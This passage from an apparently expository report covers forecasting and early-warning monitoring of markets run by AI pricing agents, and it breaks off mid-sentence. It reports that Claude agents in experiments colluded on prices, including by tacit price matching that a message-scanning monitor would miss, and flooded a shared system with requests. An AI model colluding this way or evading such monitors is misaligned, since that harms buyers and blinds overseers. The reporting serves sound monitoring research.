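Suppose a regulator charges matchers a fee of 0.5 per meeting when their share is 75%. Without the fee, matchers earn 0.25 more than undercutters, and at the speed observed earlier, their share rises by 0.7 percentage points a week. With the fee, they earn 0.25 less, so if g(x) stays the same, their share falls by 0.7 points a week.

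Such a forecast is reliable only if past payoffs resemble the new ones in a specific sense. Let w be the new payoffs at some mix and v the payoffs under a past rule at the same mix, both measured relative to the average across strategies. The *coverage condition* requires weights ρ such that

w = average of ρv over past rules, with the average of ρ² at most γ²

The error in a forecast one step of length δ ahead is then at most B(1 + γ)δ², where B depends on how large the payoffs are and how sharply payoffs and responses change with the mix. This guarantee assumes unlimited training data.

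With two strategies, γ is the size of the new payoff difference divided by the typical size of past ones. It is 1 in the example, and would be 10 for a fee that left matchers 2.5 behind undercutters. With three or more strategies, the past data may include no changes in some of the payoff differences. If past rules changed only what matchers earned relative to undercutters, we cannot estimate from the data how readily sellers would move to a third type. The condition must also hold at every mix the forecast passes through, so data from between 70% and 75% matchers do not cover a forecast that reaches 90%.

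Wang and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of simulated game. Cyclic games are versions of rock-paper-scissors, and congestion games have routes that become more costly as more agents use them. The researchers trained the method under some payoffs and tested it under others. The table compares its typical error in predicted shares over a whole path with that of the best of six alternatives, in games with four strategies:

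| How the simulated population responds | Cyclic games: payoff-aware | Best alternative | Congestion games: payoff-aware | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator dynamics | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| Projection dynamics | 0.108 | 0.160 | 0.001 | 0.042 |
| Multiplicative weights | 0.026 | 0.164 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

Under projection dynamics, the shares of rare strategies change as fast as those of common ones. The method did well on multiplicative weights, even though its theory does not cover this step-by-step learning rule.

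A method that fits past data well can still predict poorly when the payoffs change. In one test, all methods learned from ordinary rock-paper-scissors and then predicted a version with wins and losses swapped. On new paths in the original game, SINDy's error was 0.00004, compared with 0.004 for the payoff-aware method. In the reversed game, SINDy's error rose to 0.40, while the payoff-aware method's was 0.02.

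The method assumes that the population responds to incentives in the same way under every rule. When the researchers made the response depend on payoffs, the method's error in cyclic games rose from 0.017 to 0.43 at the second-strongest setting, where SIAR's error was lower, at 0.33. The error in congestion games hardly changed. AI agents may well violate the assumption. In Qian's experiment, agents should in theory have adjusted gradually to a bonus, but they all moved to one position. A monitor with data from two past rules can test the assumption by learning the costs under one and predicting the shares under the other.

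It should also update the forecast soon after a rule takes effect. When Wang and colleagues gave competing methods one path observed under the new payoffs, one of those methods beat the payoff-aware forecast in two of 12 settings.

The test on real data used YouTube's trending videos in ten countries over 122 days. The method forecast the shares of 15 content categories, using the typical number of views for each category's videos in place of payoffs. After training on three countries, it predicted the next day's shares in the other countries with an error of 0.069, compared with 0.113 for the best alternative. After 81 days of continuous forecasting, the two errors were much closer together, at 0.353 and 0.374.

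This is weaker evidence than the simulations. No rule changed, so the test measures whether a model carries over from one country to another. The data show only which videos were trending, not whether creators changed strategy. The comparison also leaves out the simplest forecast, that tomorrow's shares will equal today's, which any monitor should include as a benchmark.

### Strategies whose effects depend on the mix

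In some markets, even the way strategies affect one another changes with the mix. Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, treat trading strategies as species and the wealth invested in each as its population. Their simulated stock market has three:

- Value investors buy when the price is below their estimate of what the stock is worth.
- Trend followers expect recent price movements to continue.
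- Noise traders buy and sell largely at random.

Each strategy's wealth grows or shrinks with its returns, so the population state is the share of total wealth in each. To see how the strategies affect one another, Scholl and colleagues borrow the *community matrix* from ecology. Each entry is the change in one strategy's average return per unit increase in another's share of wealth:

Gᵢⱼ = ∂(return of strategy i) / ∂(share of strategy j)

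They estimated it at two mixes. In the first, all three strategies earn about the same, so the market is roughly in equilibrium. In the second, value investors hold more than half of the wealth.

| Effect on the returns of | More noise traders | More value investors | More trend followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **43% noise, 34% value, 23% trend** | | | |
| Noise traders | −0.9% | +0.9% | +0.8% |
| Value investors | +26.6% | −10.6% | +22.4% |
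| Trend followers | +11.1% | +15.2% | −19.3% |
| **26% noise, 55% value, 19% trend** | | | |
| Noise traders | −0.5% | +0.4% | +0.4% |
| Value investors | +8.9% | −0.8% | −1.9% |
| Trend followers | +6.8% | +6.9% | −9.7% |

Near equilibrium, each strategy earns more when either of the others grows and less when it grows itself. For example, a one-percentage-point rise in trend followers' share adds roughly 0.22 points to value investors' return. At the second mix, the same rise slightly lowers value investors' return. Trend followers still gain when value investors' share grows, so the relationship has changed from mutual benefit to predator and prey.

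In the Lotka-Volterra equations, ecologists' standard model of predators and prey, such effects are constant. Scholl and colleagues conclude that simple versions of these equations approximate their market poorly. The effects are similarly constant in payoff tables for pairwise meetings. In the price-matching market, each additional percentage point of matchers adds 0.04 to a matcher's payoff and 0.01 to an undercutter's, whatever the mix. Where more than two agents interact at once, as in a stock market, a monitor should re-estimate the effects whenever the mix changes substantially.

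Even with the right effects, forecasts of the shares would be poor because returns are so noisy. Averaged over many runs, most starting mixes move towards equilibrium. Individual runs wander, and after 200 simulated years many were still more than 20 points away. Investors cannot quickly move their money to the better strategy because they cannot tell which one it is. Traders often measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility. The number of years it takes to detect a difference ΔS in annual Sharpe ratios, at s standard errors, is about

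(s/ΔS)²

Detecting a difference of 0.1 at two standard errors would take 400 years. Profits from pricing are probably less noisy than stock returns, so a pricing tool's advantage should show much sooner.

The current mix of strategies was more useful for estimating harm than for forecasting the future mix. In a 200-year run, a simple regression on the three strategies' wealth explained 79% of the variation in price volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing. Volatility was highest when value investors had just lost much of their wealth while trend followers were still rich. These percentages come from the same run the regression was fitted to, so it would do less well on new data. Still, a monitor may be able to tell that a market has become fragile even if it can't forecast when that will happen. Scholl and colleagues note that regulators, unlike most researchers, may have the balance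 sheets needed to track each strategy's wealth.

### Cycles and chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow until forecasts become worthless. Two players are enough for this. Galla and Farmer, in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), found both cycles and chaos when two players learned games with random payoffs. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the work to larger numbers. Each player keeps a score Q for every action and updates it in every round:

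Q ← (1 − α)Q + what the action would have earned

The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ). Players with a high α forget quickly, and those with a high β respond strongly to differences in score.

When α was large relative to β, play settled at a single point. When α was relatively small, play became chaotic if one player's gain tended to be another's loss, and settled at one of many possible points if players tended to gain together. The range of settings that reliably led to a single point shrank as the number of players grew, apparently to nothing in the limit. In some runs, play looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so a long record of chaotic play doesn't show that it will stay chaotic.

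Real markets are not random games, and the players in this model are not interchangeable. If sellers are interchangeable and strategy shares change smoothly, the number of strategy types matters more than the number of sellers. With two types, the state is one number and can only move towards a resting point. With three, it can also cycle. Chaos requires at least four types, or several groups of agents with different roles. A monitor cannot remove chaos by merging types, because if the merged types behave differently, the forecast will have errors that look random.

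A chaotic market can still be predictable for a short time. The *Lyapunov time* is roughly how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Sakos and colleagues tested SIAR on a chaotic version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties slightly favour one player, and its error stayed below 0.01 for at least eight Lyapunov times. To stay below 0.01 for that long, an error growing at this rate must start below about 0.000004. Estimating a share from 400 agents gives a starting error of about 0.02, which grows tenfold, to about 0.2, in 2.3 Lyapunov times. Each additional Lyapunov time of warning requires sampling about seven times as many agents.

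To find how far ahead it can forecast, the monitor can run the fitted model from many starting points within its measurement error and note when the paths separate. Beyond that point, it can forecast a range or an average, but not the date of a particular change. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, note that under some learning rules, average play approaches coarse correlated equilibria even when play is chaotic. An average may still hide short periods of severe harm.

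Milionis and colleagues also proved that no single rule for how players change their strategies can guarantee that they reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. Their proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the equilibria form a closed loop. If every path ended on the loop, the whole space of possible strategies would have to shrink continuously onto it. This is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space does not, so some paths do not end at an equilibrium.

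Such loops are rare, but nearby games cause a similar problem. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, there are games in which no rule always leads to a state where every player could gain less than about 0.09 by switching strategies. Small changes to these games' payoffs don't remove the problem. Milionis and colleagues cite a proof by Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras that the paths of the replicator equation can be arbitrarily complex, even with two players.

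The impossibility theorem applies only to rules that use neither chance nor memory. For games without such degenerate equilibria, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that converges, but finding that rule can take exponential time. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that this difficulty is unavoidable: if every game had an efficiently computable rule that reached equilibrium, computers could also find Nash equilibria efficiently, which most researchers doubt.

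A particular market may still settle. In the price-matching market, for example, every path of the replicator dynamics ends at an equilibrium. But a monitor cannot assume that a market is heading for an equilibrium just because the payoff table has one, so it should follow the fitted dynamics and check whether they settle.

### Copies of one model

Replicator dynamics treat a population as many separate decision-makers whose random choices average out. Suppose each of 1,000 sellers has a 5% chance of switching strategy in a given week. If they decide independently, the share that switches has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. If the correlation between any two sellers' decisions is 0.1, the standard deviation is 6.9 points, the same as for ten independent sellers, and adding more sellers barely reduces it.

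Copies of one AI model can behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of its Claude models. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. When this happens, cooperation collapses in a single round, so there is no gradual decline to extrapolate in a forecast.

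In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Each agent had a reason to send requests more often if the others did, and because they all reacted alike, none held back.

Similar behaviour can also keep prices high. Anthropic had three to eight agents with identical costs compete on price, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still colluded by matching each other's public prices to the penny. A monitor that searched only for suspicious messages would have missed the price matching.

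Anthropic mostly reports striking cases rather than how often they occurred. It expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to be more alike than people in the same situation. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared language models with people more directly, using games that rewarded either choosing the same action or choosing different ones. The models' choices were very similar from the start. They adjusted to the rewards, as people did, but were worse than people at staying different when the game rewarded it. A correlation between agents' choices measured under one set of incentives may therefore not hold under another.

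Regret does not measure this risk. *The Clone Game*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, shows that all the agents in a population can share the same weakness even when welfare is as high as possible and no agent has a reason to switch strategies. An attacker who finds the weakness in one agent can exploit them all. The paper measures this exposure as *collision*, the expected rate at which an attack on one agent's behaviour also works on another. It also proposes a learning rule that rewards rare strategies. In six simple games, average collision was 0.430 under this rule and 0.569 under a standard learning rule, and the new rule kept 94% of the welfare.

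A model update can suddenly make any forecast wrong. Suppose a market with 60% matchers and 40% undercutters is moving towards low prices. If an update turns a quarter of the undercutters into matchers, the share of matchers rises to 70%, and the market starts moving towards high prices instead. This change can't be predicted from past shares because it results from a decision by the provider.

A monitor can partly correct for this problem by measuring how often agents with the same model switch strategies in the same week and widening the range of its forecasts accordingly. It can also replace its single forecast with a set of scenarios, one for a change in each major model's behaviour. Both methods require knowing which model each agent runs, which providers know but outsiders usually don't. If providers gave advance notice of updates, the monitor could test the new version in its simulator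 and estimate how much strategy shares would jump. Without access to the new version, it can identify the largest possible jump but not its direction or date.

### New strategies

Forecasts based on past shares also assume that the list of strategies stays the same. SIAR and the payoff-aware method learn how agents move between known types, so neither can predict that a new type will appear.

A profitable new strategy can spread quickly. Suppose almost every seller is a matcher, and 1% begin to offer secret discounts, which earn them nearly 8 per meeting instead of 4. At the speed estimated when matchers rose from 70% to 75%, the discounters' share would reach 10% in about four weeks. A monitor that updated its classifier once a quarter could miss the whole change.

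When the number of agents that fit no existing type rises, the monitor should estimate what their strategy earns and rerun the forecast. PSRO can find some new strategies before any agent uses them. A new strategy may also change what the old ones earn from each other, for example by driving away buyers, so the monitor may have to re-estimate the existing entries in the payoff table as well as add a row and a column.

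The monitor can also use the market's history to judge how long a forecast is likely to remain valid. If an important new strategy has appeared every 26 weeks on average, at random times, the chance that none will appear in the next 16 weeks is e^(−16/26), or 54%. So even if the fitted rule is exactly right, the forecast of 90% matchers in 16 weeks has a 46% chance of leaving out an important strategy that appears before then.

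## Tipping points and their statistical signs

The forecasts in the previous section relied on payoffs, or on a fitted rule for how agents respond to them. Ecologists and climate scientists often have neither, so they look for signs of an approaching tipping point in a system's fluctuations. A *tipping point* is a value of some slowly changing condition, such as sellers' costs, at which the state a population has settled into stops being stable. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Researchers call this *critical slowing down*, and a monitor can look for it using only a record of strategy shares.

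### Why recovery slows

Let f(x) be the rate at which a share x changes, and let x* be a resting share, where f is zero. If something moves the share slightly away from x*, the deviation y changes at a rate of about λy, where λ is the slope of f at x*. It therefore follows

y(t) = y(0) e^(λt)

The state is stable if λ is negative, and the size of λ is then the recovery rate. With three or more strategy types, the slope becomes a matrix, and its *eigenvalues* are the rates at which particular combinations of deviations grow or fade. The *leading eigenvalue*, the one with the largest real part, belongs to the combination that fades most slowly. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of work on fisheries and other shared stocks, compares the population to a ball in a well that gradually flattens. At the tipping point, the leading eigenvalue reaches zero and nothing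 pulls the population back.

A monitor rarely sees a single clean disturbance followed by a recovery. It sees a share that random events keep pushing around. After one time unit, a fraction e^λ of any deviation remains, so e^λ is also the correlation between one measurement and the next, the *lag-1 autocorrelation*. Random events add variance at some rate σ² per time unit, while recovery removes it at a rate of 2|λ| times the current variance. The two balance when

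variance = σ² / (2|λ|)

As λ approaches zero, autocorrelation therefore rises towards one and variance grows.

### Slowing down in the price-matching market

Suppose almost all sellers are undercutters, but in each time unit 1% of the sellers of each type switch to the other type at random. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 + c)x − c] + 0.01(1 − 2x)

Now let c, the profit of an undercutter that meets another undercutter, fall slowly as costs rise.

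| c | Resting share of matchers | Share above which matching takes over | Time units for a disturbance to halve | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 67% | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 32% | 1.6 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 16% | 5.4 | 0.88 |
| 0.22 | 7% | 12% | 11 | 0.94 |

All four markets look competitive. Even in the last one, fewer than 1 in 200 buyers pay the high price, because two matchers rarely meet. But disturbances there last about 30 times as long as in the first market.

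Near c = 0.21, the resting share and the threshold meet at about 9% matchers, and the competitive state vanishes. The market then moves to 99% matchers. If c later returned to 2, prices would stay high, because 99% is far above the 67% threshold. The competitive state is vulnerable because random switching steadily adds new matchers. Without that switching, it would survive at any positive c.

Near this kind of tipping point, the recovery rate shrinks with the square root of the remaining distance, so most of the slowing comes late. At c = 0.22 the market is about a quarter as far from the tipping point as at c = 0.25, and its recovery rate is about half as high.

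The change that follows crossing the tipping point can be slow. If c stopped at 0.20, just past the tipping point, the share of matchers would take about 100 time units to climb from 5% to 90%, and would stay below 20% for almost 90 of them. An authority that learned of the change while the share was still below 20% could reverse it easily. If c fell much further, the authority would have far less time.

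### Timing the recovery directly

One way to measure the recovery rate is to cause a small disturbance and time the recovery. *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* (Cavaliere, Yang et al., 2016) does this in a simulated network. Cooperators give up some of their own payoff to benefit all their neighbours, while cheaters accept benefits and give up nothing. At every step, a newcomer copies an existing agent's strategy and links to some of that agent's neighbours, and another agent, chosen at random, leaves. Successful agents are more likely to be copied.

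The researchers introduced a single cheater into a network of cooperators and waited until it had either died out or taken over. They repeated this 20,000 times for each value of q, the chance that a newcomer links to each neighbour of the agent it copies. Cooperation survived in nearly every run until q passed a threshold, then collapsed abruptly. As q rose towards that threshold, the cheaters that died out took longer to do so.

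The researchers also tracked the largest number of cheaters in each trial, the average number of links per agent, and the balance between cooperative and exploitative links. All four signs were more accurate when success influenced copying more strongly. Under weak selection, where an agent with 10 more points was only 5% more likely to be copied, they were inaccurate unless the data included measurements from close to the collapse. Under strong selection, the same lead made an agent 2.6 times as likely to be copied. The signs may therefore give poor warning in a market whose users pay little attention to what other people's agents earn.

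Cooperation was also much harder to restore than to lose. A lone cooperator among cheaters was never certain to take over, however low q was.

A market monitor could run a few test sellers that match, withdraw them, and measure how long other sellers take to stop matching. This test is safe only when the market is far from the threshold. At c = 0.22, raising the share of matchers by six points would itself tip the market.

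### Communities of language-model agents

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for slowing down in simulated communities of agents that ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The agents worked in shared factories, could attack or give resources to each other, and died if their resources ran out. In three versions of the experiment, each agent had a 50% chance of receiving a prompt to reject benevolence, power or tradition. The researchers used daily changes in the number of agents to estimate a stable community size and a lower size below which communities tended to collapse.

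| Prompt | Agents between stable size and collapse threshold | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Reject power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Reject tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The communities closest to the threshold had the highest autocorrelation, as the theory predicts. However, both columns come from the same runs, so they are not independent evidence. An autocorrelation of 0.985 implies that a deviation takes 46 days to halve, and 0.993 implies 99 days, but the runs lasted only 50 or 100 days. Communities that were still growing or shrinking towards their stable size would produce similarly high autocorrelations.

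The study compares communities under different prompts rather than following one community as it approaches collapse. It also tracks the number of agents, not their strategies. It is a useful first attempt at the measurement, but it does not show that a monitor could have foreseen a collapse.

### Warning from variance alone

Analysts usually test for a rising trend with *Kendall's τ*, which is 1 if the values always rise and −1 if they always fall. A rising trend does not by itself show that a tipping point is near. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, simulated one system approaching a tipping point and another with growing noise but no tipping point. The average τ for variance was 0.78 in the first and 0.87 in the second.

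Masuda's method, TIPMOC, looks at the shape of the rise instead. If u is the changing condition and u_c its value at the tipping point, theory predicts

variance = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

For a tipping point like the one in the price-matching market, γ is 1/2, since variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate. For several other kinds it is 1. After each new measurement, the method compares this curve with a straight line. It raises an alarm once the curve has fitted much better three times in a row, and the fitted u_c is its forecast of the tipping point.

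In seven sets of 100 simulations that approached a tipping point, TIPMOC gave a warning in at least 93% of runs. It gave no false alarms in 200 runs without a tipping point. It was much worse at locating the tipping point. Depending on the system, between 21% and 91% of its estimates were close, which Masuda defined as an error of at most a tenth of the distance from the starting condition to the true tipping point. Estimates tended to be less accurate when the alarm came early, which is when there is most time to act.

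Each variance in these tests came from 100 observations under constant conditions, and each run covered up to 50 different sets of conditions, for a total of up to 5,000 observations. Few markets would stay stable long enough to supply that many. Masuda did not apply the method to real data because there is little experimental evidence that variance grows in this way near real tipping points.

Sampling error can also mislead a monitor. With 400 sellers per sample, the variance in the measured share from sampling error alone is almost ten times as large at 5% matchers as at 0.5%. A monitor that didn't subtract this variance could mistake the increase for slowing down. Sampling error also hides the rise in autocorrelation, because errors in successive samples are unrelated. If the true share at c = 0.25 has a standard deviation of one percentage point, samples of 400 lower the measured autocorrelation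 from 0.88 to 0.40.

### Short records

Suppose a monitor measures every seller's strategy once per time unit and compares 50 measurements at c = 0.5 with 50 at c = 0.25. Autocorrelation rises from 0.65 to 0.88, but the rise is less than twice its standard error, so even this large change could be chance. At the speed of the market in the previous section, where matchers went from 70% to 75% in ten weeks, a time unit is about six and a half weeks, so each set of 50 measurements would take more than six years.

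Measuring more often would barely improve the estimate of the recovery rate. Its precision depends mainly on how many disturbances arise and fade during the record, and daily measurements don't increase that number. Slow recovery makes the problem worse because each disturbance takes longer to fade.

Comparing many parts of a system at once can partly replace a long record. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, simulated networks of nodes, such as habitats or groups of people, and measured how much the nodes differed at a single moment. The plain variance across nodes was an unreliable warning sign. In some simulations it fell as the tipping point approached, because the nodes' ordinary differences were shrinking.

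The researchers therefore subtracted each node's own baseline, measured far from the tipping point, before calculating the variance. They tested this on 40 networks under ten combinations of system and changing condition. In eight of the ten combinations, the new measure rose increasingly steeply before the tipping point in at least 85% of networks. It kept most of its performance with up to 80% of the nodes hidden.

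A monitor could treat local markets, such as towns with a few petrol stations each, as the nodes. It would need baselines from a period when all the markets were competitive, so it would have to start collecting data well before any sign of trouble. It would also have to check that the markets were not all reacting to the same event, such as a software update.

### Signs without a tipping point

Slowing down can also appear when no tipping point is near. In *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions*, Looker, Rock and Dyson (2026) show that variance and recovery time can both increase without a loss of stability. This happens in systems where a disturbance can grow for a while before it fades. It cannot happen with two strategy types, because one type's share can only move back towards its resting value or away from it. With three, a rise in one type can temporarily cause a rise in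 another.

The choice of test cases can also create false confidence. In 1968 the California Supreme Court overturned a conviction that rested on a probability calculation. A mathematics instructor had put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than one in 12 million. But several people in a large city might match, so this was not the chance that the defendant was innocent. Confusing these two probabilities is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

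In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue that researchers make a similar mistake when they test warning signs only on systems known to have collapsed. They simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so that no tipping point was approaching, and picked out 266 that had died out by chance. Before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation rose more often than in the simulations as a whole.

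A population collapses by chance only if an unusual run of bad luck carries it far from its resting size. If that run falls at the end of the record, it appears as increased variance and autocorrelation. These cases should not count as successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because at the time of the warning each was still more likely to recover than to collapse.

Testing a monitor's signs only on markets where prices had become collusive would be the same error. The test should include markets that stayed competitive, or use every run from many simulations under the same conditions. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of an approaching tipping point to the 266 collapses, and it gave no false warnings, but they caution that this does not make model-based methods immune to the fallacy.

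Even with sound tests, reducing missed events increases false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings measured this trade-off in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012). In their simulations, a variance threshold low enough to detect 90% of approaching tipping points also gave a false alarm in 49% of stable cases. Their model-based method did no better, with a false alarm rate of 55%.

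### Changes that come without slowing down

Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) conclude in their review, *Early warning signals*, that some systems shift suddenly without slowing down beforehand. They add that a pattern that signals danger in one system can be a sign of safety in another.

*Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks* (Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross, 2014) describes one such case. A *saddle* is a resting state that is stable against some disturbances but not others. For example, a population without a certain disease can stay healthy for years, and recover quickly from many disturbances, until somebody brings in the infection.

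Saddles should be common in complicated systems. If each of 20 independent directions has a 90% chance of being stable, there is only a 12% chance that all 20 are. Real systems are less random than this, but a market with many possible strategies has many ways to be unstable.

A market full of matchers is a saddle if a seller that offers secret discounts could earn nearly twice as much as they do. Measuring how the market recovers from ordinary undercutting cannot reveal this while nobody offers such discounts. Once a seller starts offering them, the discounters' share grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises in a straight line, which Kuehn and colleagues propose to look for. At the speed used earlier, a single discounter among 10,000 sellers would grow to 1% of the market in about seven and a half weeks, with little effect on the average price. Discounters would be good for buyers, but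 a harmful new strategy would spread in the same way.

In a simulated game used to illustrate the idea, agents choose whether to cooperate and also change whom they interact with. At some settings, almost all agents cooperated for long periods, interrupted by large outbreaks of defection. The logarithmic measure changed direction shortly before these outbreaks. It detects a change that has already begun, so it gives less warning time than slowing down would. A monitor can improve its chances of detecting such a change by plotting, on a logarithmic scale, the number of agents that fit no known type.

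### Mixed evidence from financial crises

Financial markets are the closest real test, because many participants react to one another and the data are plentiful. Kozłowska, Gubiec and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical symptoms of catastrophic bifurcation transitions on financial markets*, report that a stock-market bubble linked to the 2008 financial crisis showed both slowing down and *flickering*, in which a system jumps back and forth between two states. But according to Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, Guttal and colleagues (2016) found no slowing down before historical market crashes, and Diks and colleagues (2019) reached a compatible conclusion.

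Garcia Seuma studied seven crashes in the Bitcoin futures market between 2022 and 2025. Traders there borrow heavily, and when their losses grow too large, the exchange sells their positions, which pushes the price down further and forces more sales. The results can depend on choices such as the length of the averaging period, so Garcia Seuma repeated each calculation in 39 ways.

For five of the crashes, 67% to 85% of the calculations showed the autocorrelation of prices rising beforehand. For the other two, which followed sudden news about tariffs, only 3% and 10% did. This may be because the five crashes developed over hours or days, while the tariff news affected prices within minutes. With seven events, this is only a hypothesis. The study also does not compare these rises with changes in ordinary periods, so some may have been routine.

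Rising variance was no help, because it appeared before nearly every crash whatever else was going on. But the variance of one measure, the ratio of aggressive buying to aggressive selling, fell before all six crashes with data. Garcia Seuma compared this with 300 ordinary moments and found that the six falls together were very unlikely to be due to chance. Two of the falls were within the normal range, though, so the sign is too weak to warn of a particular crash.

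Taken alone, the record crash of October 2025 suggested that the sign to watch was in borrowing and order flow, but in the crash of August 2024 it was in prices instead. Anyone who tries many variables on one past event will probably find one that fits, so monitors should choose their variable beforehand and test it on other events.

Early warning signals have also performed poorly in field tests outside finance. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports one such failure, in predicting the collapse of honey bee colonies.

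### Committed minorities

A population can also tip while its conditions stay the same, if enough agents stick to a different behaviour whatever the others do. *Critical mass* is the smallest share of such committed agents that moves the population to a new equilibrium. In experiments with people, it has been about 25%.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied tipping points in groups of 24 or 48 language-model agents. In each round, two randomly selected agents each picked a name from a list. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last few rounds and did not know they belonged to a group. Every group still settled on a single name.

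The agents often had no preference between two names when they first chose, yet their groups settled on one name much more often than the other, a bias that testing agents one at a time would have missed. In one example, first choices split 51% to 49%. By the third interaction, the likely combinations of past successes and failures had moved the split to 56% to 44%, and later interactions reinforced the lead.

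The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one name and added agents that always used the other. The critical mass was larger for the name that groups tended to favour. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, repeated the measurement with four small open-weight models and larger sets of words, using a mathematical model of large populations. The table includes some of their results for a DeepSeek model, with words numbered as in the study:

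| Agents | Established convention | Alternative | Committed share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | less favoured name | favoured name | 2% |
| Llama 2 70B | favoured name | less favoured name | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | less favoured name | favoured name | none |
| DeepSeek | word VI | word V | 3% |
| DeepSeek | word V | word VI | over 63% |
| DeepSeek | word V | word I | 21% |
| DeepSeek | word I | word V | 29% |

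The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48. In the Llama 3.1 groups, the population abandoned the less favoured name even with no committed agents. The numbers should not be applied to current markets, because all these models are far less capable than today's and the conventions are arbitrary words with equal payoffs.

The variation matters more, because word V looks very secure in a test against word VI, but a third as many committed agents are enough to replace it with word I. A convention's robustness therefore depends on the alternative, and a monitor that reports one figure for it should report the lowest across all the alternatives that agents might plausibly adopt. With eight conventions, there are 56 ordered pairs to test. Flint and colleagues also found that a third available option can raise or lower the critical mass even if nobody promotes it, so the tests should include every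 option that agents have.

The critical mass also depends on payoffs when the alternatives are not equally good. In the price-matching market without random switching, committed matchers must make up more than c/(1 + c) of all sellers to tip a market of undercutters. This threshold is 67% when c is 2 and 20% when c is 0.25. A critical mass measured last year may be far too high if costs have changed since.

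The size of the test population also affects the result. Flint and colleagues found that in small groups the critical mass can vary substantially from run to run, and that its average can rise or fall with group size before stabilizing. A test with 24 agents may therefore misestimate the critical mass for a platform with thousands, and repeating the test at the same size would not fix this.

Every measured threshold also depends on how long the researchers waited. Flint Ashery and colleagues gave most of their groups 30 rounds per agent to switch. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated agents on a network who copied the majority of their neighbours, while committed agents moved from place to place. In many settings the committed minority always won eventually, and its size affected only how long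 this took. A monitor should therefore state the period a threshold refers to, and choose one at least as long as the expected time between inspections.

It should also repeat the tests whenever a widely used model changes, since even Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 behaved differently. Between tests, it can count the agents that keep to one convention even when this puts them at a disadvantage, and compare their share of the population with the lowest critical mass it has measured.

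## Alarm rules, false alarms and what can follow an alarm

A monitor that tracks strategy shares, recovery times or committed agents needs a rule for when a reading justifies an alarm. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is run once. If it is rerun every week on all the data collected so far, with an alarm raised whenever the result is significant, the chance of a false alarm is higher because random variation can produce a significant result at any check. If each week adds the same amount of independent data and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is 14% after five checks, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

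Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare this practice to p-hacking, in which researchers repeat analyses until one gives a significant result. Their alternative lets the monitor check after every round while keeping the total risk of a false alarm below a limit the monitor sets beforehand.

### A bet against equilibrium

The method starts from the assumption that the players are at a Nash equilibrium and looks for evidence against it. After every round, for each player and each action that player could have taken, the monitor calculates

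X = what the player earned − what the alternative would have earned

It holds the other players' actions fixed and scales payoffs to between 0 and 1. At an equilibrium no alternative is better on average, so X averages zero or more.

The monitor then makes an imaginary bet that the alternative is better. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies the stake in each round by

E = 1 − λX

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. When the alternative would have earned more, X is negative and the stake grows. At an equilibrium, E averages at most 1, so the monitor cannot expect to make money. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the assumption being tested is an *e-value*.

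The product of the e-values so far measures the evidence against equilibrium. If the players are at an equilibrium, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who started with 1 and quit on reaching 20 would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a game that gives the gambler no advantage. The 5% limit covers all rounds together, so the monitor can check the product any number of times.

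A monitor that follows several players makes many such bets and has to divide the 5% among them. The alarm threshold is therefore

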